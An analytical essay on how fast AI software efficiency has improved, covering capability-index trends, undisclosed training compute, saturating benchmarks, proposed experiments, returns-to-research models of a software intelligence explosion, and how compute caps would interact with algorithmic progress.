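If reasoning training was a large one-off gain, capabilities should have risen faster when it arrived. Epoch AI looked for such a change in its Capabilities Index, using models from December 2021 to December 2025, only 17 of which set a new record. The best score rose by 8.3 points a year until April 2024 and by 15.5 points a year afterwards, about 1.9 times as fast (90% interval 1.3 to 3.1). A trend with one bend fitted better than a straight line in 80% to 90% of resamples, depending on the test, but Epoch AI didn't compare it with a smoothly accelerating curve.

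The bend in the trend line comes five months before the first reasoning models, which may be a result of how the line was fitted. Epoch AI's *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (2026) found that reasoning models started with a jump in performance and then improved two to three times as fast as other models. A line that can bend but not jump has to steepen early to reach the higher scores.

The same report found acceleration in three of four measures. Those three are mostly about programming and maths. The exception was WeirdML, a set of unusual machine-learning tasks on which models get only five attempts and no outside tools. This may be because developers haven't aimed their reinforcement learning at this kind of work, but WeirdML also has only about a year of results from before reasoning models, so a change would be hard to detect.

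The index can grow faster without faster software progress, because it measures capability without accounting for compute. The 2025 slope from Ho and colleagues, converted to index units using the scores of GPT-4 and GPT-5, implies that a fivefold increase in training compute adds roughly 6 points. If compute grew fivefold every year, other causes added about 2 points a year before April 2024 and 9 points a year afterwards. In compute terms, software progress rose from 1.7-fold to 11-fold a year. But if half of those 9 points came from longer answers, progress at a fixed answer length was only about 3.3-fold a year. These rates are only illustrations, because the slope is very uncertain.

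Compute may also have grown more slowly than this for the models that set the records. Epoch AI's *AI software progress* reports that OpenAI used less training compute for GPT-5 than for GPT-4.5 and concentrated on post-training a smaller model. GPT-5 still scored 150 on the index, compared with 137 for GPT-4.5, so the gain must come from some mix of better methods, better data and longer answers. Epoch AI can't separate these causes in the wider trend either, because developers began using more reinforcement learning and longer answers within the same few months.

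## Why has measurement fallen behind the models?

OpenAI released its first reasoning models in September 2024, but the most cited estimate of algorithmic progress uses no model from after 2023. The estimate comes from a 2024 study by Ho and colleagues, which official reviews still relied on two years later. In January 2025, the *International AI Safety Report* (2025), an expert review written for governments, took a rate of 3 times a year from the study and extrapolated it to a 27-fold gain by the end of 2026. *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025), from Google DeepMind, used the same study that April. The *International AI Safety Report 2026*, published in February 2026, gives a range of 2 to 6 times a year and again attributes it to "a 2024 study". Its benchmark chart runs to November 2025, so its evidence on efficiency was about two years older than its evidence on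 ability.

The range of 2 to 6 is close to the study's original 95% interval, but with updated data the interval is 1.5 to 64. Readers of the 2026 edition therefore see a much narrower range than the evidence supports, although the edition warns elsewhere that such estimates are highly uncertain.

| Work | Published | Newest models or methods covered |
|---|---|---|
| Hernandez and Brown | May 2020 | 2019 |
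| Ho and colleagues, on loss | 2024 | 2023 |
| Gundlach and colleagues | November 2025 | Mid-2023 |
| Ho and colleagues, on benchmark scores | December 2025 | 2025 |
| Scher | 2025 | September 2025 |
| Patel and Han | September 2026 | 2025 |

The statistical studies from late 2025 were only months behind the models they covered, but experiments have been slower. The newest methods in Gundlach and colleagues' broad breakdown of individual inventions were more than two years old. In August 2025, Millidge proposed separating data from recipes, and Patel and Han published their grid 13 months later. In November 2026, Epoch AI's dashboard of trends listed software efficiency among the causes of progress. It gave yearly rates for training compute and chip performance per dollar, but none for software.

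### Undisclosed compute

To use a released model in an estimate, researchers need its release date, its capability and its training compute. They can usually get the first two quickly. OpenAI began releasing GPT-6 Astra on 3 September 2026, and by 16 September Epoch AI had scored it 166 on its Capabilities Index. Epoch AI scores Anthropic's Claude Fable 5, released in June, at 162.5, with an interval from 159.3 to 165.8. If a fivefold increase in compute adds about 6 points, as it seems to in Meta's model families, an error of 3 points in the score corresponds to an error of a little over twofold in compute.

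The compute is far more uncertain. In 2020 OpenAI wrote that training its image model iGPT-L took roughly as much work as one V100 chip could do in 2,500 days. Epoch AI's *Estimation*, the documentation for its database, converts this into a total by multiplying the time by the V100's peak speed of 1.25 × 10^14 operations per second and an assumed utilisation of 30%, which gives 8.1 × 10^21 FLOP.

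OpenAI has published much less about Astra. Axios (2026), in *"Welcome to the AGI era," OpenAI says as GPT-6 Astra debuts*, reports that the company called it its largest training run ever and said it used more than 100,000 chips in Texas. The statement omits the length of the run, and a run of 180 days uses six times as much compute as one of 30 days. Utilisation of 50% instead of 30% would multiply the compute by another 1.7, and 8-bit arithmetic, which typically doubles a chip's speed, by another 2. Together these unknowns make a 20-fold difference, and the type of chip and the exact number are also uncertain.

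Counting operations from the model's size and training text doesn't work for Astra either. The EU's AI Act required OpenAI to publish a summary of its training data, using a form with three ranges for the amount of text: under 1 billion tokens, 1 billion to 10 trillion, and more than 10 trillion. *Public Summary of Training Content for GPT-6 Astra* (2026) puts Astra in the top range. DeepSeek-V3, a model from almost two years earlier, was trained on 14.8 trillion tokens and would fall in the same range. The summary gives no parameter count or compute figure. It also says that OpenAI used GPT-5.4, GPT-5.5 and GPT-5.6 to write some of the training data, so even a correct figure for Astra's own run would omit some of the compute used to make the model.

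Epoch AI labels its estimates of training compute by the width of their 90% intervals. "Confident" means within a factor of 3, "Likely" within 10 and "Speculative" within 31. Its estimate for the original GPT-4 is speculative because it is based on second-hand reports of the hardware and training time. Suppose a new model seems to match one from a year earlier with a fifth of the compute. If the estimate for the new model could be wrong by a factor of 31 either way, the yearly efficiency gain could be anywhere from a factor of 0.16 to 155. Using many models reduces the error only if their errors are independent, and analysts often make the same assumptions about several closed models.

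When hardware details are missing, Epoch AI sometimes estimates a model's training compute from its benchmark scores. It fits a curve to models with known compute and finds the amount that would normally produce the score. This is a sensible way to fill a database, but it can't be used to measure efficiency. If most models need 10^26 FLOP to reach some score and a new one needs only 10^25, the curve still assigns the new model 10^26, which hides its tenfold advantage. Epoch AI therefore tells researchers to exclude these estimates when they study how benchmark scores depend on compute.

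As of 22 September 2026, the largest training run known to Epoch AI was still the one for xAI's Grok 4, from July 2025, at about 5 × 10^26 FLOP. If the largest runs had kept growing fivefold a year, the record would have been over 3 × 10^27 FLOP by then. Developers don't always use more compute for each new model. GPT-5 probably used less than GPT-4.5, though this is Epoch AI's inference, not a figure from OpenAI.

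Estimates for whole companies are better. Epoch AI published a set of them in *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026). OpenAI is the only frontier developer that has directly disclosed its computing capacity over time. Measured in electrical power, it was about 0.2 gigawatts at the end of 2023, 0.6 a year later and 1.9 at the end of 2025. But OpenAI uses this capacity for all its work, and in 2025 it divided its compute about evenly between research and serving users. Epoch AI estimates that only about 10% of the roughly $5 billion of research compute OpenAI used in 2024 went to the final training runs of released models. Without knowing that share for each year and model, researchers can't infer much about a single training run from a company's total.

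### Benchmarks that run out

The capability figure has a different problem, because tests stop distinguishing between models before a long series of scores can form. FrontierMath Tier 4 is a set of 50 very hard mathematics problems from Epoch AI. *The last high wall of AI mathematics has fallen!* (QbitAI, 2026) reports that the best model solved about 5% of them at the test's launch in July 2025, and that GPT-6 Astra scored 97.6% in September 2026. OpenAI's announcement, *GPT-6 Astra*, gives 98%.

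The two scores come from different sets of problems. In June 2026, after its audit found errors in 42% of the problems across all tiers of FrontierMath, Epoch AI issued a corrected version of Tier 4 with 43 problems, described in *FrontierMath Tier 4 (v2)* (2026). Posts collected in Backlist's *FrontierMath v2 audit fixed errors in 42% of problems* indicate that the corrections raised scores but left the ranking of models broadly the same. The corrections can't explain much of the rise, because even if 42% of the original Tier 4 problems had been impossible to answer correctly, a model that scored 5% on the whole set would have scored about 9% on the sound ones.

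Even without the change, only scores from the middle of this rise would be of much use for measuring efficiency. A score of 5% is two or three problems out of 50, so one lucky answer changes it by a third or more. At 97.6%, only about one problem remains, so even a model ten times better could barely score higher. The useful measurements have to come from models released within those 14 months, and few of those models have a good compute estimate.

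Scores can also depend on the software around the model. OpenAI reports 99% for Astra on ARC-AGI-3, a set of unfamiliar puzzle environments. The ARC Prize Foundation (2026), which runs the test, measured 62.7% with its standard software and 99.9% with software that used OpenAI's features for managing long contexts. An analyst has to choose between these scores before estimating any reduction in training compute.

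Benchmarks saturate quickly, so Epoch AI joined many of them into one scale. This works only if some models have scores on both old and new tests. After correcting FrontierMath, Epoch AI therefore retested a selection of earlier models, which is possible only while their developers keep them available.

### Methods and data as trade secrets

AI companies run the comparisons that outside researchers want. *Where have the really big AI models gone?*, from the AI news publication Transformer, describes heavy spending by companies on experiments to find which training recipes work best. Sholto Douglas of Anthropic calls such tests essential before a developer commits to a long and expensive training run. The results are valuable to competitors, so companies have good reason not to publish them. In his February 2026 essay, Ho says that some researchers at AI companies may already know the answers.

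Open models help less than one might expect. *Puro-2B* (2026), a report on a small, fully open model, explains that downloadable models often come without their full recipe and training data. The model's developers had to train their own models to find out whether a change in pre-training still matters after fine-tuning.

OpenAI once published its own efficiency measurements. In 2020, *Measuring the Algorithmic Efficiency of Neural Networks*, by its researchers Hernandez and Brown, estimated that effective compute for the largest AI experiments rose 7.5 million times between 2012 and 2018. They multiplied a 300,000-fold increase in compute by a 25-fold gain in efficiency, but the efficiency figure came from a single image-recognition task. Anthropic has since given two rates, an informal estimate of 3 times a year for post-training and Amodei's guess of 4 times a year, but not the experiments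 behind them. Ant Group's comparison of mixture-of-experts and dense models is a much better measurement, but it covers one kind of change.

More often, developers publish a comparison without an efficiency figure. The *Solar Open 2 Technical Report* (2026) describes training a mixture-of-experts model with 10 billion parameters on 300 billion tokens, once with the data recipe of the developers' previous model and once with the new one. The new recipe scored higher on every group of benchmarks, by 0.216 on English coding and 0.146 on English mathematics. To calculate a compute-equivalent gain, the developers would also have had to train the old recipe with more compute, and they had no commercial reason to do that.

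### Why experiments can't simply replace observation

Unlike released models, an experiment could show what GPT-4's methods would have achieved with ten times the compute. It would also avoid selection bias. But nearly all public experiments are tiny. Patel and Han's largest run was about 50 million times smaller than Grok 4's. Ho spoke to Hans Gundlach and got the impression that Gundlach's team had kept its experiments small because it had little compute.

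Small experiments can make an idea look better or worse than it would be at large scale. Alex Paino, who helped pre-train GPT-4.5 at OpenAI, said that many software ideas "look good at small scale, but don't look good at large scale." Ho adds that learning from human preferences and training for reasoning would plausibly have been a waste of time on a model like GPT-2, although both became very important for larger models. If an invention helps only at frontier scale, researchers can measure its effect directly only by training a model at that scale.

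The *International AI Safety Report 2026* puts the cost of such a run at about $500 million in compute, and expects $1 billion to $10 billion for the next generation. To make Millidge's comparison of old and new recipes and data, a company that has already trained the newest combination would have to train three more models, all of which would probably be worse than the one it already sells. The three would cost about $1.5 billion, which is three times what OpenAI is thought to have spent on all its final training runs in 2024.

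Old methods also need tuning at every model size, or the new ones look better than they are. Trying eight learning rates, as Gundlach and colleagues did with their small models, would cost $4 billion for a single training recipe at frontier scale. Researchers could instead extrapolate the best settings from small models, but nobody knows whether the trend in those settings holds at larger sizes for an abandoned recipe.

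### The experiments that Ho and Whitfill propose

Anson Ho and Parker Whitfill argue in *The software intelligence explosion debate needs experiments* (Epoch AI, November 2025) that researchers have learned most of what they can from existing data. They propose three kinds of experiment.

They want researchers to isolate the contribution of data by controlling which recipe and text each model gets. This would show how much of the gain comes from data, how much comes from recipes, and whether the two reinforce each other. Patel and Han's grid is such an experiment, and a university group could repeat it with larger models. The title of *Puro-2B* claims a model comparable to Alibaba's Qwen2-1.5B for less than $5,090. At that price, a grid of seven recipes and seven datasets would cost about $250,000, or $2 million with eight learning rates for each combination. Public grids would still be limited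 to public data, and only the companies could test their own data.

*It's All Training* (2026) is a smaller example with more compute per model. It compares three 600-million-parameter models that differ only in their pre-training data: Wikipedia, educational web documents, or synthetic text. Each of the web models was trained on roughly 150 billion tokens, which by the 6ND formula is over 50 times the compute of Patel and Han's largest run. The model trained on synthetic text scored 16 to 17 points higher on multiple-choice tests, even after the other two had extra training in the answer format. But those two scored 24.0% and 25.6% on the MMLU exam, where guessing gives 25%. Scores this close to chance can't show how much more compute the older kind of data would need to match the synthetic text, so an experiment like this also needs easier tests or larger models.

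Ho and Whitfill's second proposal is to allocate compute to researchers at random and see how much progress each group makes. This would show how far a shortage of compute for experiments slows the discovery of better methods. Ordinary records can't show this, because the companies with the most compute also tend to attract strong researchers. A large AI company could run the trial among its own teams, or a funder could run it with academic groups. Ho and Whitfill don't give a price, but giving 20 teams $100,000 of compute each and another 20 teams $1 million each, for example, would cost $22 million before salaries.

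Such a trial would be hard to interpret. If a few rare inventions account for most progress, most teams will find nothing important in a year, and the average for each group will depend on whether one team gets lucky. Teams also read each other's work, so a discovery by a team with more compute would soon help the others. As a cheaper alternative, Ho and Whitfill suggest checking whether past advances came mostly from organisations with a lot of compute, or repeatedly from the same people. This requires only historical records, but those records would leave out companies' unpublished inventions.

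The remaining proposal is to train old and new methods at a series of sizes and see whether gains found in small models persist. This would show which improvements depend on scale and how far researchers can trust small tests. The largest run accounts for most of the cost. If each run uses ten times as much compute as the one before, the smaller runs together add only about 11%. If a frontier run costs $500 million and cost rises in proportion to compute, comparing two methods up to a hundredth of that scale would cost about $11 million, and up to a tenth about $110 million. Both figures assume that the researchers choose good settings the first time. A well-funded institute or a government could pay for the smaller study. Ho and Whitfill acknowledge that very few organisations have enough compute for the last factor of ten.

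## What does the uncertainty do to forecasts?

Until someone runs such experiments, forecasters have to choose a rate of software progress anywhere from barely above 1 to well over 10 times a year. How much the choice matters depends mostly on whether they expect training compute to keep growing.

### From effective compute to a date

Many timeline models work with effective compute. The forecaster estimates how much effective compute some future ability requires, then projects compute and software separately until their product reaches that amount. If compute grows by a factor of g a year and software by a factor of s, the time needed to multiply effective compute by M is:

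years = ln M / (ln g + ln s)

The table applies this to three annual rates of progress: the usual estimate of 3x, the 1.13x that remains after the full ninefold correction (probably too low), and Ho's guess of 10x.

| Software progress per year | Effective compute after 3 years, compute growing 5× a year | Effective compute after 3 years, compute fixed | Years to reach 1,000×, compute growing | Years to reach 1,000×, compute fixed |
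|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.13× | 180× | 1.4× | 4.0 | 57 |
| 3× | 3,400× | 27× | 2.6 | 6.3 |
| 10× | 125,000× | 1,000× | 1.8 | 3.0 |

If compute keeps growing, effective compute after three years is about 700 times larger at the highest rate of algorithmic progress than at the lowest. But the dates when it reaches a thousandfold increase are only about two years apart, because growth in compute accounts for much of the increase in every case. If compute is fixed, software is the only source of growth, and the same increase takes from 3 to 57 years.

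Misjudging the rate of software progress can shift a forecast by years. Ajeya Cotra's "bioanchors" model, which compares the compute that transformative AI would need with what developers can afford, originally gave a median arrival date of around 2050. In his essay for Epoch AI, Ho cites the writer Scott Alexander's argument that this date may have been more than a decade too late because Cotra underestimated software progress.

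The AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, also uses effective compute, but in its latest model software progress accelerates as AI systems improve and speed up research, rather than continuing at a fixed yearly rate. One of the developers says the model counts the step from GPT-4 to GPT-5 as a 10,000-fold increase in effective compute. OpenAI released the two about 2.4 years apart, so effective compute grew roughly 45-fold a year. If compute itself grew fivefold a year, software contributed the remaining factor of about 9. The developer estimated that AI assistance sped up progress by a factor of only 1.1 when GPT-5.2-Codex was among the newest models. On that estimate, people were still responsible for nearly all the progress, and the forecast depends on how quickly that factor rises.

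### When compute stops growing

The fixed-compute columns in the table probably overstate progress, because every historical rate comes from a period when compute was growing. Gundlach and colleagues estimate that growth in compute alone raises the Transformer's gain over an LSTM by about 63% a year. If a measured rate of 3 times a year includes this growth, new methods and data contributed a factor of only 3/1.63, or 1.84, a year. Three years at fixed compute would then multiply effective compute by about 6 instead of 27.

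Forethought finds a similar slowdown using the same experiments. Efficiency doubled about every 7 months with the historical growth in compute, but would have doubled about every 13 months if every model had been trained on 10^18 FLOP. Even the slower pace came almost entirely from the switch from LSTMs to Transformers, so it is a poor guide to periods without a similar invention.

*The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues, 2026) gives a deliberately extreme example. The usual assumption is that capability depends on A × T, where A is the quality of the algorithms and T is training compute. The paper replaces this with min(A, T) × T. If T is 100, raising A from 10 to 100 increases the result from 1,000 to 10,000, but raising A further adds nothing until the developer gets more compute.

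They also give a reason to doubt that a freeze would be this bad. Researchers may have found methods that suit large runs because they were preparing for large runs. If compute stopped growing, they would have more reason to look for methods that make better use of a fixed amount, as some academic groups already do.

A freeze would also slow research by limiting experiments. Whitfill, Snodin and Becker (2025), in *Forecasting AI Time Horizon Under Compute Slowdowns*, assume that compute for experiments is the only input that limits algorithmic research. Under that assumption, the long-run growth rate of software is proportional to that of compute. If compute grew 2.2-fold a year instead of 5-fold, which is half the growth rate on a logarithmic scale, software progress would fall from 3-fold to 1.7-fold a year. Effective compute would then grow 3.9-fold a year instead of 15-fold.

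Whitfill and colleagues apply this to time horizons, a measure from the research organisation METR. A model's 50% time horizon is how long a skilled person would need for tasks that the model completes half the time. Using OpenAI's spending projections, in which compute growth slows from about 2028, they forecast a one-month horizon in 2033 instead of 2029. At 80% reliability, the delay grows to seven years, because models reach this harder milestone later and more of the remaining progress falls in the slow period.

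As a check, they compared models of different sizes within the Llama 3.1 and Qwen 2.5 families. The time horizon rose with compute at a similar rate in both families, as the theory predicts, though it levelled off somewhat for the largest models. Two families are weak evidence for a forecast into the 2030s. The forecast also starts from a trend in which horizons doubled every 7 months, and METR has since measured faster growth, so the length of the delay is more useful than either date. The biggest limitation is that the model assumes AI researchers cannot make up for scarce compute.

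### The returns to research

To include that possibility, forecasters need to know how much software progress a given amount of research produces. Most use a model that the economist Charles Jones published in 1995 to explain growth in whole economies:

dA/dt = c × A^(1−β) × R^λ

A is software efficiency, R is research effort and c is a constant. The exponent λ measures how much the pace of progress rises when more researchers work at the same time. It is below 1 if they duplicate each other's work. The exponent β measures how much harder new ideas become to find as A rises. Dividing both sides by A gives the growth rate of efficiency:

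growth rate of A = c × R^λ / A^β

This rate stays constant if λ times the growth rate of R equals β times the growth rate of A. Rearranging gives the *returns to research*, r:

r = λ/β = (growth rate of A) / (growth rate of R)

If r is 2, doubling research effort eventually makes software four times as efficient. If r is 0.5, it improves efficiency by about 41%.

If AI systems take over all the research, and the number a company can run grows in proportion to A, then R does too, and the growth rate of A becomes c × A^(λ−β). With λ at 1 and β at 0.5, r is 2 and each doubling of efficiency makes growth 41% faster. With β at 2, r is 0.5 and each doubling halves the growth rate, so progress slows. In this simple model, a *software intelligence explosion*, in which progress keeps accelerating without any growth in hardware, happens when r is above 1.

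Ho and Whitfill estimated r in two ways in their 2025 article for Epoch AI. First they used the number of published papers to measure research effort, which gave central estimates above 1. Then they used OpenAI's own inputs since late 2022. They put the growth of its compute at 1.3 a year and of its staff at 0.85, as continuous rates, which correspond to factors of about 3.7 and 2.3. They gave compute a weight of about two thirds, their estimate of its share of research spending. Software progress of 3 times a year is a continuous rate of 1.1, so:

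r = 1.1 / (0.67 × 1.3 + 0.33 × 0.85) ≈ 0.96

During an explosion, AI labour would grow quickly while compute for experiments stayed roughly fixed. With these weights, doubling the researchers without adding compute raises research effort by only about 26%. Ho and Whitfill cut r to about a third to account for this bottleneck. The table shows how both versions of r change with the rate of software progress.

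| Software progress per year | r | r adjusted for fixed compute |
|---|---|---|
| 1.13× | 0.11 | 0.04 |
| 3× | 0.96 | 0.32 |
| 10× | 2.0 | 0.66 |
| 32× | 3.0 | 1.0 |

As the assumed rate of algorithmic progress rises from 3x to 10x a year, the unadjusted value goes from just under the threshold of 1 to well over it. The adjusted value reaches 1 only at about 32x a year, which is above nearly all the central estimates for the frontier.

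The calculation assumes that software has improved at a constant rate and that OpenAI's own staff and compute are the inputs that matter. But OpenAI also benefits from research at universities and other companies, where inputs have probably grown more slowly, so the true r may be higher. Weighting staff and compute by their shares of spending assumes the company divides its budget efficiently between them. The model treats better AI as more researchers instead of smarter ones, but Ho and Whitfill point out that infinitely many copies of GPT-2 would achieve little. It also doesn't limit how much research can happen at once, so with enough researchers it predicts almost unlimited progress in five minutes.

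### Can researchers replace experiments?

The cut to one third assumes that extra researchers can partly make up for missing compute. Whitfill and Wu (2025), in *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*, show that the condition for an explosion depends on σ, which measures how easily labour can replace compute. If σ is above 1, labour can replace compute well enough that the unadjusted r has to exceed 1. If σ is exactly 1, the adjusted r has to exceed 1. If σ is below 1, experiments hold back progress however many researchers there are. An explosion would then be possible only if each discovery made the next so much easier that even a constant number of human researchers could have produced an explosion.

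Their data don't settle which case applies. Labour and compute look like good substitutes if researchers can learn from experiments of any size, but strong complements if experiments have to grow with the largest training runs. Chan, Winter and colleagues (2026), in *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?*, consider it an open question whether experiments have to grow this way. Findings from small experiments may not hold at the frontier, but researchers can already extrapolate some results from very small runs and might get better at it.

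*Compute Requirements for Algorithmic Innovation in Frontier AI Models* (Barnett, 2025) lists 36 pre-training innovations used in Llama 3 and DeepSeek-V3 and estimates the compute used for the paper that introduced each one. About half needed no more operations than training GPT-2, and about half needed no more hardware than eight NVIDIA H100 chips. The experiments in the original Transformer paper took about 4 × 10^19 FLOP on a single machine. Nine of the 36 innovations needed almost no operations because they made existing calculations run more efficiently without changing the result.

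This makes a strict bottleneck on experiments less likely, but the figures leave out failed attempts, the earlier research behind each paper, and most of the later tests at larger scale. Among innovations that needed significant compute, the number of operations also grew 2.5-fold a year, and Barnett's trend reaches a median of 10^24 FLOP by 2028. But these researchers had little reason to limit their compute, so they may have used more than they needed.

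The Transformer shows why forecasts should treat discovering an algorithm separately from using it. Its inventors needed little compute to find it, but most of its measured advantage appeared only when developers trained much larger models. A million AI researchers with fixed hardware might find the next Transformer quickly and still have to wait for the chips that would make it valuable.

### Does faster measured progress make an explosion more likely?

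Daniel Eth and Tom Davidson argue that existing estimates of r are too low because they assume software improves only 3-fold a year. Ho accepts this in his essay for Epoch AI and says his own estimate of 10-fold a year should raise r several-fold. But r depends on the logarithm of the yearly rate, so going from 3 to 10 raises it by a factor of 2.1. The calculation also needs software progress and research inputs from the same years. Ho isn't sure how fast software progressed before post-training became important, and if his estimate applies only to recent years, combining it with slower growth in research effort from earlier years makes r too high.

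Ho's main objection, which is sound, is that the usual calculation counts gains from larger training runs as gains from research. As an illustration, removing the 1.63-fold yearly gain in the earlier example lowers r from 0.96 to 0.53 at a measured rate of 3, and from 2.0 to about 1.6 at a rate of 10. With the adjustment for fixed experimental compute, the figure for a rate of 10 falls to about 0.5.

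Ho considers an explosion less likely than he did before he looked into scale dependence, but he still gives about a 15% chance to software improving by five orders of magnitude in one year. AI researchers might find inventions that help greatly at today's scale, but he thinks these are hard to find, since people would otherwise have found them already. He is less sure that training compute would limit gains from better data, because AI systems might be able to build better practice environments for reinforcement learning on existing hardware.

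Forethought argues that scale dependence could also have the opposite effect. It lowers the estimate of past progress at fixed compute, but it makes the past a worse guide to the future. If new methods become useful only above certain amounts of compute, an explosion that begins when developers can train on 10^32 FLOP might produce many methods that don't work at 10^27. Nobody can measure those methods in advance, so scale dependence widens the range of possible outcomes more than it shifts the best guess.

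Data could also hold back an intelligence explosion, especially if better data caused most of the past gain. Forethought's *Data bottlenecks won’t prevent an intelligence explosion* (2026) identifies two ways this could happen. Developers now pay experts for training examples, but once AI systems surpass those experts, they will have to create better examples themselves. AI systems may also be worse at using techniques they invent than those developed by humans, because new techniques lack the millions of human-written explanations and programs from which models learned about Transformers.

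Forethought concludes that these problems would slow an explosion without stopping it. Even if every step takes 50% longer, each step can still be shorter than the last, and Forethought would be surprised if data problems more than doubled the total duration. This depends on the percentage slowdown staying about the same at each step. If creating better-than-human data gets harder as the systems improve, later steps could take longer than earlier ones. Forethought takes the compute problem more seriously. If holding training compute fixed would halve the pace of progress, r would also halve, which Forethought says "could very plausibly block" an explosion.

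Chan and colleagues, who include Geoffrey Hinton, Yoshua Bengio, Davidson and Eth, make a more alarming projection. They take central estimates of r between 1.2 and 1.9 from Ho and Whitfill's method of counting papers. If r stayed in that range after full automation and no other bottleneck appeared, they calculate that AI progress would become ten times faster within about 1.5 years. But Ho and Whitfill's own adjustment for compute would reduce these values of r to between 0.4 and 0.6. Chan and colleagues acknowledge that the evidence on compute is mixed, and their projection assumes that compute is not a bottleneck.

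### Is the feedback loop strong enough now?

AI systems already do part of AI research, which raises the question of whether this feedback loop is close to sustaining itself. Cunningham and colleagues break the loop into three links: how much efficiency rises with research effort, how much capability rises with efficiency, and how much research effort rises with capability. Progress accelerates on its own if the product of the three is above 1.

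They set the first link, r, at about 1 by assuming that software efficiency and research effort both grow threefold a year. For the second, they estimate that the Epoch Capabilities Index rises by 6.5 points each time compute grows 2.7-fold (one unit of its natural logarithm). The third link therefore has to exceed 1/6.5, which means each additional point on the index has to raise research productivity by about 15%. One point is a small step in capability, equal to the difference between Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.7 and Opus 4.8.

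To estimate the current value, Cunningham and colleagues compare Opus 4.8 with Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which scores 16 points lower and dates from early 2025, when AI had no clear effect on engineers' productivity. Anthropic's staff have since reported a fourfold gain, or about 9% per point over the 16 points. Cunningham and colleagues think the reported gain is very likely too high. They conclude that the loop is not yet self-sustaining but is getting stronger.

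The margin is smaller than it looks, because the threshold depends on the disputed rate of software progress. If that rate is 10 times a year instead of 3, with the growth of research effort unchanged, r is about 2.1 and the threshold falls to about 7%, below the estimated 9%. But the slope of 6.5 comes from comparing different models, so it probably includes some of the gain from better methods as well as the gain from compute. Within Meta's model families, the slope is closer to 3.7, which raises the threshold back to about 13%. The 9% is also an average. If the whole fourfold gain had come in the last 8 of the 16 points, each of those points would have added 19%.

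Direct evidence on AI research agents is less dramatic. METR researchers had an agent search for ways to speed up the training of NanoGPT, a small language model that people compete to train as quickly as possible. The agent found improvements cheaply at first, but progress levelled off after a few thousand dollars. Paying people kept producing gains for much longer, at roughly $2,500 for each 1% speed-up. The agent's result comes from one run on one task, so it doesn't show how soon newer agents would stop finding improvements.

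An acceleration could also be temporary. Suppose training involves two processes that each use half the compute, and AI systems can improve only one of them. Even if that process eventually needed no compute, total efficiency would only double. Cunningham and colleagues think such spurts are likely, since some parts of AI research are much easier to check automatically than others.

### Rules that cap training compute

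Some proposals to limit AI would prohibit training runs above a certain size. Forethought discusses a draft international agreement with a limit of 10^24 FLOP. Better methods and data let developers do more under a fixed limit each year. The last column shows the effect if half of the measured progress, on a logarithmic scale, depended on growing compute.

| Software progress per year | Effective compute under the cap after 5 years | If half of the progress needs growing compute |
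|---|---|---|
| 1.13× | 1.8× | 1.4× |
| 3× | 243× | 16× |
| 10× | 100,000× | 316× |

If algorithms improve threefold a year, a training run at the limit would in five years be equivalent to one using about 2.4 × 10^26 FLOP with today's methods, or half of what xAI used for Grok 4. To keep effective compute constant, regulators would have to cut the limit to a third of its previous level each year, reaching about 4 × 10^21 FLOP after five years. The draft agreement would instead prohibit research on better algorithms, although it says such a ban may be "controversial and normally a bad idea".

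If half of the gains need growing compute, the cap lasts much longer and the case for banning research is weaker. This dependence on scale has the opposite effect on plans that let training runs grow while trying to slow algorithmic research. *AI 2040*, a policy scenario that Forethought discusses, would let runs grow from 10^26 to 10^32 FLOP by 2035. Developers would find important inventions harder to overlook in runs that large.

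Barnett doubts that capping researchers' compute would by itself slow algorithmic progress much. About half of the inventions on his list would have been possible under very strict limits, and he thinks US export controls on chips are unlikely to slow such discoveries in rival countries. But he counts inventions without measuring how much each one contributed. If a few of the blocked inventions mattered most, a limit that blocked half of the list could block much more than half of the progress.

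How long a cap works also depends on which models developers had trained before it took effect. Matching Grok 4 under a cap of 10^24 FLOP requires a 500-fold fall in the compute needed. That takes 5.7 years if the compute needed falls 3-fold a year, but 2.2 years at Scher's median catch-up rate of 16-fold a year. The faster rate is plausible if Grok 4 or similar models remain available for distillation, but it doesn't apply to abilities that no model has reached.

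For the same reason, a catch-up rate is the wrong input for a forecast of an intelligence explosion. Putting a catch-up rate of 16 into Ho and Whitfill's formula gives an r of 2.4, but part of the progress measured by that rate comes from copying models that another developer has already paid to train.
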